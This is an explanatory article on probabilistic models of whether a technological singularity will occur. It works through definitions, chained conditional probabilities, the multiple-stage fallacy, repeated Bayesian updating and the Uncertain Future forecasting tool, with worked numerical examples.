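# Probabilistic models of whether a technological singularity will occur

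## What a technological singularity is and what its probability means

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period of technological change so fast that it breaks with all earlier experience. In most accounts the cause is artificial intelligence (AI) that helps to build better AI, which then builds even better AI. People who have studied the idea disagree on whether a singularity will happen, when it would happen and what would count as one. Since about 2009 researchers have tried to estimate its probability. They use models to combine beliefs about many uncertain quantities, such as the growth of computing power and the difficulty of further research, and calculate the probability that those beliefs imply.

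Three probabilities are easy to confuse: that AI reaches human level, that technological progress then speeds up, and that the speed-up is large enough to be called a singularity. Someone can assign a probability of 90% to human-level AI and 5% to a singularity without contradiction.

### Origins of the idea

In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam gave no mechanism, but the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed one in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion"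 would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted both men and made the term popular in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He also noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, so the word already referred to two different events.

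### Nine meanings of one word

The philosopher Anders Sandberg later counted more. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings from the literature:

- **Accelerating change:** technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
- **Self-improving technology:** better technology speeds up the development of still better technology.
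- **Intelligence explosion:** smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop.
- **Superintelligence:** minds smarter than human ones come into existence.
- **Prediction horizon:** change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee from present knowledge.
- **Phase transition:** the world shifts to a new form of organisation, for example one in which AI succeeds humanity.
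- **Complexity disaster:** growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis.
- **Inflexion point:** growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when acceleration turns into slowing.
- **Infinite progress:** the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg doubts that more than a few people, if any, find this plausible, though some growth equations have the property.

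Sandberg groups the definitions in the list mainly under accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Any of these can happen without the others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This is accelerating change, at least on those measures, but human researchers could produce the same curve by finding a good new method, without any feedback loop. An intelligence explosion might last some months inside one company and end before it affected the wider economy. A single machine with unpredictable behaviour might create a prediction horizon without changing the growth statistics.

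The probability of a singularity depends heavily on how the term is defined. If it means accelerating change in the loosest sense, steady exponential growth is enough, and the probability is close to 100% because the world economy has grown that way since 1900. The probability is close to zero if a singularity requires infinite progress.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, looked for what all careful accounts of the singularity share and found three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. A singularity that requires all three can be no more likely than the least likely of them. Someone who gives acceleration 80%, superintelligence 60% and discontinuity 20% cannot give Eden's singularity more than 20%. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, doubts the discontinuity. Eden reports that he accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but sees no reason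 to think that superintelligence would matter more than earlier jumps in complexity. Eden also distinguishes a singularity of machines from one of enhanced humans, and probabilistic models deal mostly with machines.

People still disagree about what "singularity" means. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that the singularity has arrived. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) asked two South African experts, who agreed on the test for a singularity but disagreed about whether it has been met.

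### Making the event measurable

A model needs an outcome that somebody could check. Modellers have mostly used a growth threshold for the world economy, a speed-up in AI progress, or a named AI capability.

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, uses an economic measure and defines "explosive growth" as the world economy growing by 30% a year, which doubles it every two to three years. Since 1900 it has grown by about 3% a year, doubling every 20 to 30 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which world product in some year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries from a crash. If world product fell from 100 to 70 and recovered to 95 the next year, it would have grown by 36%, but this would not count under the stricter definition because 95 is below the old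 peak.

METR (2025), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measured AI progress itself. It used effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. METR asked forecasters for the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had grown fourfold a year over those six years, it would have multiplied by 4,096, and matching that in two years would require 64-fold growth a year. Eight experts on AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting, gave 8%. METR and its partners relied on the judgement of an imagined panel of experts to decide when two very different models perform equally well, and some participants still seem to have read the question in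 different ways.

The third kind of definition is based on what an AI can do. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines several levels of ability. One of the lowest is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The highest is artificial superintelligence, which beats the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin by which those humans beat the median professional.

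A forecaster can expect highly capable AI without expecting economic growth anywhere near 30% a year. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists considered a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms all software engineers, can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and controls robots that do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people. They gave this scenario an average probability of 14%. Their median forecast for American growth in that scenario was about 3.5% a year, and even the upper end of their 80% range for 2050 was 7%. Some of them pointed to slow adoption, others to shortages of energy and chips. Davidson uses growth theory to reach a very different view, that if AI can replace human workers in most jobs, standard growth models often predict explosive growth.

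Suppose AI systems take over much of AI research at the start of 2027, and effective compute grows at three times its 2018–2024 pace for two years. The world economy grows by 5% in each of those years. Then good ideas become scarce, and progress slows permanently.

| Definition | Does this future count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Six years of AI progress in two (METR) | Yes | The two years just meet the condition |
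| Intelligence explosion | Arguably | AI did speed up AI, but the loop soon weakened |
| Inflexion point (Sandberg) | Yes, if growth follows an S-curve | Acceleration gives way to lasting slowdown |
| World growth of 30% a year (Davidson) | No | Growth reaches only 5% |
| Artificial superintelligence (AI Futures Project) | Unclear | It depends on how capable AI was at the start |
| Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence (Eden) | Probably not | Only the acceleration is certain |

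Two modellers could be equally sure that this future is coming, and one would report a probability of 100% where the other reported zero.

### Probability without frequencies

The twenty-first century happens only once, so no one can check the probability of a singularity by repeated trials, as they could with a coin toss. A critic may therefore fairly ask what a figure such as 10% refers to.

The Uncertain Future was a web tool that combined a user's own estimates into a forecast about AI. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* treats a probability as a degree of belief that already guides people's choices, and writing it down as only making that belief explicit. For example, someone who steps off a kerb looks left and right for cars but does not look up for falling anvils. That person treats cars as more probable than anvils without needing a table of anvil accidents.

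In betting terms, giving a singularity a 10% probability means considering $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. The "Dutch book" theorems show that prices that break the rules of probability can commit a bettor to a certain loss. Suppose someone gives a 60% probability to a singularity by 2100 and a 50% probability to there being none by then. That person would consider $60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if a singularity happens by 2100, and $50 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $110 together and exactly one of them pays, so the buyer loses $10 either way.

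The FAQ answers a weaker objection, that in total ignorance every number is as good as any other, by arguing that people are not totally ignorant. They judge human colonies more likely on Mars than on Neptune, and human colonies on Neptune more likely than badger colonies there. Trends, rough analogies and theory must be supplying some information.

According to the same page, someone who gives a probability of 5% expects, in about 19 cases out of 20, to learn later that the true answer is close to zero, so a fall from 5% to almost nothing is no great embarrassment. A rise from one in a million to 5% is embarrassing, because someone with coherent beliefs who starts at one in a million has at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever making that revision.

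These are reasons to use probabilities, but they don't determine which probability to assign to a singularity. A person who assigns 1% to a singularity and 99% to no singularity avoids the sure loss, and so does a person who assigns 90% and 10%.

### Conditional probability

Conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. For example, if human-level AI arrives in 40 of 100 imagined futures, and explosive growth follows in 10 of those 40, the probability of explosive growth given human-level AI is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The probability that both happen is 10 out of 100, or 10%, which equals 40% times 25%.

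Davidson's headline estimate is the product of two probabilities. He put more than 30% on human-level AI arriving early enough for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100, and more than one third on such explosive growth following if AI arrived in time, which together give at least 10%. Two years later, *Explosive growth from AI automation* put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

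Conditional probabilities also show what would change a forecaster's mind. METR's superforecasters raised their estimate from 8% to 18% when told to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' estimate rose only from 20% to 20.5%, so most of the gap between the groups disappeared. These figures are only suggestive because there were so few participants.

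### Whether and when

A probability distribution divides 100% among all the possible answers to a question. If the question is when a singularity will happen, one possible answer is "never". For example, a person might assign 50% to a singularity by 2050, 20% to one after 2050 and 30% to "never". The median date is then 2050, but the probability that a singularity ever happens is 70%, which a reader can't work out from the median date alone.

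Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is a forecast of when the singularity would happen. In the same essay, he allows that it may not happen at all, but gives no probability for that outcome. He describes a world in which people fail to automate the increasingly complex design of computers, hardware stops improving, and very powerful machines never "wake up".

Recent forecasts usually come as percentiles. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The remaining 10% covers all later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. The same forecaster separately estimated a 30% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years.

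Some forecasts also leave out whole classes of futures. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. The dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. One forecaster's 80% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2035 depends on this assumption, so an overall forecast must also include futures with a pause, a war or strict regulation. If such a slowdown had a probability of 25% and would cut the 80% to 40%, the overall probability would be 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%, or 70%.

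### Log-normal distributions and simulation

Many of the quantities in these models are uncertain by factors of ten or more. Suppose a researcher's best guess is that human-level AI needs 1,000 times the computing power of today's largest systems, but that 100 or 10,000 times is also plausible. A bell curve represents this uncertainty badly. If it were centred on 1,000 with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1,000, it would assign a 16% probability to amounts below zero, which are impossible.

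The log-normal distribution applies the bell curve to the logarithm instead, so equal steps represent equal multiples. With a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the researcher gives a probability of about 68% to a figure between 100 and 10,000, and about 95% to one between 10 and 100,000. The curve never goes below zero, but its long upper tail pulls the average up to about 14,000, far above the best guess of 1,000. The Uncertain Future used the log-normal for most of its questions because a product of many independent factors tends towards this shape. For dates, it counted the years from 1950, since a log-normal needs a zero point.

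A model has to combine several such distributions, usually by Monte Carlo simulation, which means running the model many times with randomly drawn inputs and counting how often each outcome occurs. For example, a model might combine the guess of 1,000 for the computing power that AI needs with a guess that 100 times today's will be available in 2040, again with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. A run that draws a need of 300 and a supply of 50 fails, while one that draws a need of 40 and a supply of 900 succeeds. If the two quantities are independent, about 2,400 of 10,000 runs succeed, so the model's probability of enough computing power by 2040 is 24%.

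Comparing only the best guesses, 100 against 1,000, would suggest that there will not be enough. The 24% comes entirely from the width of the uncertainty around those guesses. Narrowing both standard deviations to a factor of three lowers it to about 7%. The Uncertain Future warned its users that people tend to make such ranges too narrow, and in this example that mistake would leave out most of the probability.

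## Multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps

The simplest models of a singularity need no distributions and no simulation. Their makers list the events that would have to happen one after another, give each a conditional probability and multiply. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, which he wrote around 2010, the physicist Michael Nielsen took three events from Vinge's essay:

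- **A:** people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- **B:** those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence, and soon far exceed human beings.
- **C:** the world changes beyond recognition, which is the singularity.

If C can happen only when B happens, and B only when A happens, then

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

where p(B|A) stands for the probability of B given A. The factors correspond roughly to the arrival of human-level AI, a speed-up after it, and a speed-up large enough to count.

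Nielsen asked what range of probabilities a reasonable person, from sceptic to enthusiast, might hold for each factor, rather than defending a single value. He then multiplied the low ends together and the high ends together.

| Position | p(A) | p(B given A) | p(C given B) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest range, low end | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Widest range, high end | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |
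| Moderate range, low end | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Moderate range, high end | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |

The most sceptical estimate in the table is one in 500, which Nielsen considered unlikely but still close to a serious possibility. A less extreme person would reach a few per cent or more, which he thought quite high for so remarkable an event. Each row assumes that a person is equally sceptical at every step. Someone who thinks human-level AI is likely, self-improvement is hard and its consequences would be large might instead choose 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, which gives about 13%.

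### The case for each range

Nielsen's main argument is that an extreme probability implies an understanding nobody has. He cites a 1960 experiment in which people who were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. Giving A a probability of 0.01, he argues, would require deep insight into how human thought works and how it compares with computing. Giving it 0.99 would require ruling out unknown bottlenecks and a collapse of civilisation within the century, and he puts the chance of collapse at a few per cent or more.

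It isn't obvious that ignorance supports a range of 0.1 to 0.9. One commenter on Nielsen's post replied that people who know less should allow a wider range, from one in a billion to just short of certainty. Another asked whether the method would give a respectable probability to any teacup in the sky. Nielsen answered that a teapot orbiting Saturn deserves a tiny probability because people know that few spacecraft have gone there and that engineers tightly control spacecraft weight. His answer explains how knowledge can justify a very low probability, but not why ignorance should justify at least 0.1. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) expressed a doubt that favors a lower probability. He had a background sense that detailed visions of the future, including his own, generally turn out wrong.

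Much more information about A is available now than in 2010, such as the AI Futures Project's forecasts for its Automated Coder, although A requires broader abilities than replacing coders. The range for B still mostly reflects ignorance. Nielsen says only that there might be a bottleneck and that nobody can show there must be one. The main technical question about an intelligence explosion is whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder, and the chain reduces this question to a single number.

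The low end for C, 0.2, represents the view of sceptics who think that superintelligent machines might take no interest in people, or that faster theoretical discovery would not change much. A commenter found this too low for a world with machines that could cure cancer or design cheap fusion reactors. Raising it to 0.5 lifts the bottom of the widest range from 0.2% to 0.5%, and Nielsen said he would not quibble with that.

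The wording of C matters more. In the comments, Nielsen regretted describing the world as "utterly unrecognizable" and said that C was about machines replacing humans as the most intelligent race on Earth. B already includes computers far more intelligent than people, so under this definition C follows almost automatically from B. If p(C|B) is 1, the widest range becomes 1% to 81%.

### Splitting a step in two

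An anonymous commenter objected that the answer depends on how many steps the chain is divided into. For example, one could insert a step B′ between B and C, in which the new intelligences care about the physical world rather than retreating into virtual worlds of their own. By Nielsen's standard, a reasonable person could assign any probability from 0.2 to 0.9 to B′, and likewise to C given B′. The probability of getting from B to C then ranges from 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The extra step lowers the bottom of the whole range from 0.2% to 0.04% and the top from 73% to 66%, without any new evidence about AI.

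Nielsen replied that the formula is an identity, like (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b². If C requires B′ and B′ requires B, then p(C|B) = p(C|B′) × p(B′|B), so adding B′ as a step doesn't change the overall probability. He is right about the mathematics. Someone who thinks p(C|B) is 0.2 has to give the two smaller steps probabilities that multiply to 0.2, such as about 0.45 each. If p(C|B) is 0.9, two equal steps need about 0.95 each.

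The commenter is right that Nielsen's way of choosing the numbers is inconsistent with the identity, because the same range can't be reasonable both for a step and for each of its parts. If a step with probability 0.9 is split into two equally likely halves, each half must have a probability of about 0.95. If anything above 0.9 sounds overconfident, nobody may choose 0.95, and the top of the range for the whole step falls below 0.9. The commenter calculated that if A has a probability of at least 0.1 and consists of three equally likely parts, each part must have a probability of at least 0.46.

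A later commenter pointed out that the equation fails if P means a human estimate of probability, because people who estimate an event directly and then estimate its steps will give answers that don't match. The psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994) reported experiments in *Support Theory* that support this. People gave different probabilities for the same event when it was described differently, and they judged a hypothesis less likely when the experimenters spelled out the alternatives to it. A longer chain spells out more ways for a singularity not to happen, so estimates would probably drop with each added link, even among people who know the formula.

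Nielsen also had a more practical answer. The anonymous commenter had listed a chain of nine links, such as designing software capable of human-level intelligence, building the hardware, and running the software on it. If eight of the links each had a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, their product would range from one in 100 million to 43%. Nielsen looked only at the links between designing the software and running it long enough to reach human level. The low values there implied that even if people knew how to build a working AI, there was a 99% probability that they would never do it. He rejected those values because he didn't believe any reasonable person could argue for this. While writing the post, he had also tried several ways of splitting A, and could not get its probability much below 0.1 without a strained assumption.

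### The conjunction fallacy and its opposite

One reason to multiply probabilities is to avoid the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. In July 1982, a group of professional forecasters typically gave a probability of about 0.14% to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year. Another group typically gave 0.47% to both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break. The break happens whenever both events happen, so the second estimate should not have been higher. A detailed story about a laboratory whose AI redesigns itself and transforms the economy by 2040 can mislead readers in the same way, and multiplication makes each added detail lower the probability.

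In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warns against listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a middling probability and multiplying them to get a tiny number. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, the product is 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances at 2%.

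By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* reports that prediction markets gave him about 75%. Silver's 25% was a conditional forecast for exactly the situation that arose, so this gap is better evidence against his chain than the nomination itself, since events with a probability of 2% sometimes happen. Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

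Yudkowsky suspects that Silver had not imagined how much four victories would change his view of Trump. This effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each step in Nielsen's chain has a 90% chance once the previous step has happened, and if it is hard, each has a 10% chance. The probability of A is then 50%. If the forecaster gives every step 50%, the probability that all three happen comes out at 12.5%. But if A happens, research is probably easy, so the probability of B rises to 82%, and if B also happens, the probability of C rises to 89%. The correct product is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%. Larger models have the same problem when their inputs tend to rise and fall together.

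Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning in stages. His especially bad example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he had wanted cryonics to work, and that he had set his threshold for signing up before he built the model. He conceded that it is very hard to fully imagine that surprising early steps have succeeded. His first version also had so many categories of "other" failure that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He still thinks the method generally works well, and points to businesses that estimate how many customers will get through each stage of a sale. But those businesses can count thousands of customers at every stage, and no such data exist for any step towards a singularity.

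*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* shows how hard it is to settle whether a particular chain commits the fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiplied ten probabilities for an AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.4%

They admit that any framework with ten factors "is almost fated to produce low odds", since the ten would have to average about 79% to give even 10%. But they say that they kept the steps general enough to cover many paths, and that they made their estimates conditional. For example, they assumed that in a world close to such an AI, chip factories would be built much faster than today, but war and regulation would also be more likely. So they did not simply multiply unconditional guesses, though they may not have adjusted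 them far enough. Their estimate also uses a demanding definition, which includes cheap, capable robots at 60%. An intelligence explosion in software would not need the robots, and without that factor the product is 0.7%.

One partial check is to divide the same argument into fewer steps. Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, which is a different event from a singularity. He multiplied his probabilities for six premises, 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, and got about 5%. When he rewrote the argument with three premises, 65% × 35% × 20% again gave about 5%. He had the first answer in mind when he wrote the second version, and he says the exercise does little to guard against bias. He also warns that a short argument can hide steps that a long one would make explicit. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to above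 10%.

Splitting a question into many parts can also make an outcome look too likely. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines someone who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Without thinking about any particular year, the person gives each one a 99% chance of survival, which sounds cautious enough. Together, these estimates imply a 63% chance of extinction within the century.

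### Other routes to the same outcome

Nielsen's formula also holds only if C is impossible without B. A commenter on Nielsen's post pointed out that C may be possible without B. Computers of merely human intelligence could transform the world because people could copy their software without educating each copy, and run it faster than a brain. Vinge's biological route to superhuman intelligence would not need such computers.

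If p(A) is 0.5, p(B|A) is 0.5 and p(C|B) is 0.6, the chain gives 15%. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that human-level AI transforms the world without rapid self-improvement, and a 5% chance that something else does so if human-level AI never arrives.

| Route | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, then self-improvement | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 15% |
| Human-level AI without self-improvement | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 7.5% |
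| No human-level AI | 0.5 × 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Any route | sum of the three | 25% |

No future can belong to two rows, so their probabilities can be added. The product of a single chain is therefore only a lower limit on the probability of the outcome. Carlsmith treated his 5% as a lower limit and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that did not fit his premises.

The routes that a chain leaves out can be more likely than the chain itself. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five steps and got a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. Harms objected that people might also use an obedient AI to do something terrible, which the blogger himself had put at 8%. Extra routes need the same care as extra steps, because ten far-fetched routes at 3% each add 30 percentage points to the total.

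### Repeated use of Bayes' theorem

Ignoring the connections between steps in a chain usually makes the final probability too low. It can make the probability too high when the calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) used the theorem in *The Advent of Technological Singularity* to build what they considered the first objective metric of how close the singularity is, and arrived at 83%.

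They chose nine abilities that a general AI should have, such as learning, creativity and reasoning, and seven achievements of AI programs. They gave each ability a starting probability of 50%, reasoning that no theorem or law of nature rules it out. They then updated each probability on the achievements, one at a time.

The updating is easiest to follow in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The column for reasoning in Lara and colleagues works out as follows.

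| Achievement | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (chess) and DeepMind's Atari player | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| AlphaGo (Go) | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| AlphaZero (Go and chess, self-taught) | 3 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Libratus (poker) | 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| EQP (proof of a mathematical conjecture) | 4 | 36 to 1 | 97.3% |
| Watson (television quiz) | 5.67 | 204 to 1 | 99.5% |

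This multiplication is valid only if each ratio takes the earlier achievements into account. AlphaZero came from the same company as AlphaGo, played the same game and used related methods. Once AlphaGo had won, a stronger successor was likely whether or not machines would ever reason in general, so AlphaZero's ratio should be close to 1. With a ratio of exactly 1, the final odds are 68 to 1, or 98.6%. If all four successes reflect the single fact that skilled teams can write programs for well-defined tasks, they should count only once. Counting them once gives only 85%, even at the largest of the four ratios. Treating the successes as independent lets the odds grow without limit. Ten more game victories, each with a ratio of 3, would bring them to about 12 million to 1.

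Lara and colleagues quote a rule from the mathematician George Pólya that counts against their own ratios. Confirming a result adds almost no support for a hypothesis when people would have expected that result even if the hypothesis were false. A chess or quiz program is a good example of such a result. Their list also contains only successes, so no probability in the table can fall.

The 83% is the plain average of the nine final probabilities. Six are above 90%, one is 60%, and two are still at 50% because the list contained no evidence about them. These are answers to nine different questions, whereas averaging can be a sensible way to combine several people's answers to the same question. If a general AI needs all nine abilities, its probability can't exceed the lowest figure, 50%, and if the abilities are independent, the product is about 14%. The average also depends on how many abilities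 are listed, just as the product for a chain depends on its number of steps. Adding three more abilities without evidence would lower the average to 75%.

The table's result is labelled the probability of the singularity, but Lara and colleagues conclude from it that general AI will be achieved, and they give no date. So 83% is at best a value for A without the hundred-year limit. Multiplying it by Nielsen's moderate ranges for B and C would give a probability of a singularity between 5% and 53%.

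## Joining many variables in one network: The Uncertain Future

Unlike a single chain of steps, The Uncertain Future allowed for more than one route to the same outcome and for probabilities that change from year to year. This web tool turned a user's own estimates into a forecast about AI. Seven people at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built most of it in the summer of 2008 and announced its release in December 2009, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Uncertain Future*, a catalogue entry for the source code. Users entered their uncertainty about computing, neuroscience, war and other matters, and the tool plotted the probability that either human-level AI or a worldwide catastrophe would have arrived by each year up to 2070.

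### Distributions instead of stories

Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, explained why they wanted such a tool. The best-known futurists each described one detailed future, but so many variables affect AI that covering the plausible outcomes would take a great many scenarios. Even experts become too confident about a specific future they can easily picture. Rayhawk and colleagues argued that, as a result, people neglect the broad category of "everything else" in policy. They also distrusted simple extrapolation, because a trend can break when the conditions behind it change.

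They instead asked users for a separate probability distribution for each variable. Many users then found that they had given less than half of their total probability to the story they had thought of as the main one, since every added detail makes a story less likely.

Separate inputs also help people find out where they disagree. If one user gives human-level AI by 2060 a probability of 30% and another gives it 70%, they can compare their answers and may find that they disagree only about neuroscience. The site listed experts' views next to each question, so someone who knew nothing about nuclear war could use an expert's figure.

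### Cross-impact and trend-impact analysis

Forecasters had been combining uncertain events for decades before 2009. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966, and one of its first uses was a card game that Kaiser Aluminum gave away for its hundredth anniversary. Each card described a future event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events.

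Gordon's *Cross-Impact Method* (1994) describes the computer version. Experts estimate the probability of each event and, for every pair, the new probability of one event if the other happens. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the program takes the events in random order, randomly decides whether each one happens, and adjusts the odds of the others. In one of Gordon's examples, an event's probability rises from 25% to 60% if a second event happens. Its odds rise from 1:3 to 3:2, so the program multiplies them by 4.5 whenever the second event occurs.

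The experts' answers must be consistent. If event M has a probability of 60% and event N has a probability of 50%, then both occur in at least 10 and at most 50 of 100 imagined futures. The probability of N given M must therefore lie between 10/60 and 50/60, or 17% and 83%. An expert who says 90% has contradicted an earlier answer, and Gordon considered finding such contradictions one of the method's main benefits. Its main drawback is tedium, since 40 events require 1,560 conditional judgements. The matrix also covers only pairs of events, so it misses effects that appear only when three events coincide.

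Trend-impact analysis, one of Gordon's contributions (Glenn, 2024, *A great gentle Giant has left us*), starts with a curve fitted to past data. *An enhanced approach for Trend Impact Analysis* (Agami, Omran and colleagues, 2008) notes that forecasts based only on historical data have well-known limits. The method therefore adjusts the curve for possible surprises, each with a probability and an effect. If a trend points to 100 units of computing per dollar in 2030, and a disruption has a 20% chance of halving that figure, the adjusted forecast is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50, or 90.

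Rayhawk and colleagues regarded both methods as related to their own. They argued that the curve and the surprises in trend-impact analysis approximate a single probability model, in which a quantity follows a trend and receives random shocks. They proposed continuous-time Bayes nets as a common mathematical language for all such models, which would let researchers add variables and data one piece at a time.

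### Bayes nets with a clock

A Bayes net is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables that depend directly on it. Each variable has a table or distribution that gives its probabilities for each state of the variables pointing to it. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, but if each depends directly on at most two others, at most 40 probabilities are needed to calculate the probability of every combination. As long as the arrows form no loop, those probabilities can't be inconsistent with one another the way entries in a cross-impact matrix can. The tables can also represent the joint effect of several causes.

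An ordinary Bayes net contains no time. Modellers can copy the diagram once for every month or year, but then they have to use the same time step for fast and slow processes. In a continuous-time Bayes net, each variable instead changes at a certain rate, and the rate depends on the current state of other variables. If the rate is q, the average wait is 1/q and the probability of a change within time t is

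1 − e^(−qt)

Nodelman, Shelton and Koller (2013), in *Continuous Time Bayesian Networks*, illustrate this with hunger. A hungry person starts eating at a rate of 2 per hour, which means an average wait of half an hour and a 63% chance of starting within that time. For a person who isn't hungry, the rate is 0.01 per hour, an average wait of 100 hours. Arrows may also form loops, as when hunger leads to eating, eating fills the stomach, and a full stomach ends the hunger.

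Loops would be useful in a model of technology, where better computers help people design better computers. The Uncertain Future had none, and Rayhawk and colleagues called it an early trial with many simplifications. They fixed the diagram in advance, so users could change the numbers but not the arrows. In each imagined history, most uncertain quantities received one random value at the start and either kept it throughout or followed a path determined by it.

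### The calculation for one year

The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* divides the problem into four questions: whether human-level AI is possible, how long it would take under business as usual, what happens if a catastrophe interrupts research, and what happens if people find ways to improve their own brains. The illustrative calculation below is for 2060, and all its inputs are invented.

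**Brain-like AI.** The developers used the term "neuromorphic AI" for software that copies the brain in enough detail to reproduce general intelligence, so that programmers need not understand how it works. *A5 Math*, a help page on the site, gives three conditions for it and multiplies their probabilities:

P(brain-like AI) = P(AI is possible) × P(enough hardware) × P(enough neuroscience)

The user gives 90% to AI being possible in principle. This probability is the same in every year.

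There is enough hardware if the best-funded project can afford the computing power that brain-like AI needs:

computing per dollar > computing needed ÷ dollars available

Suppose the best guesses are that the project needs 10^18 operations per second and has $100 million (10^8 dollars). It then needs 10^10 operations per second for each dollar. The best guess for what a dollar will buy in 2060 is 10^12, a hundred times as much. All three quantities have log-normal distributions, so the calculation is easiest in powers of ten. The standard deviations are 2 powers of ten for the computing needed, 0.5 for the money and 1 for computing per dollar, which combine to √(2² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 2.3. The expected margin of 2 powers of ten is 0.87 of this combined standard deviation, so the probability of enough hardware is 81%.

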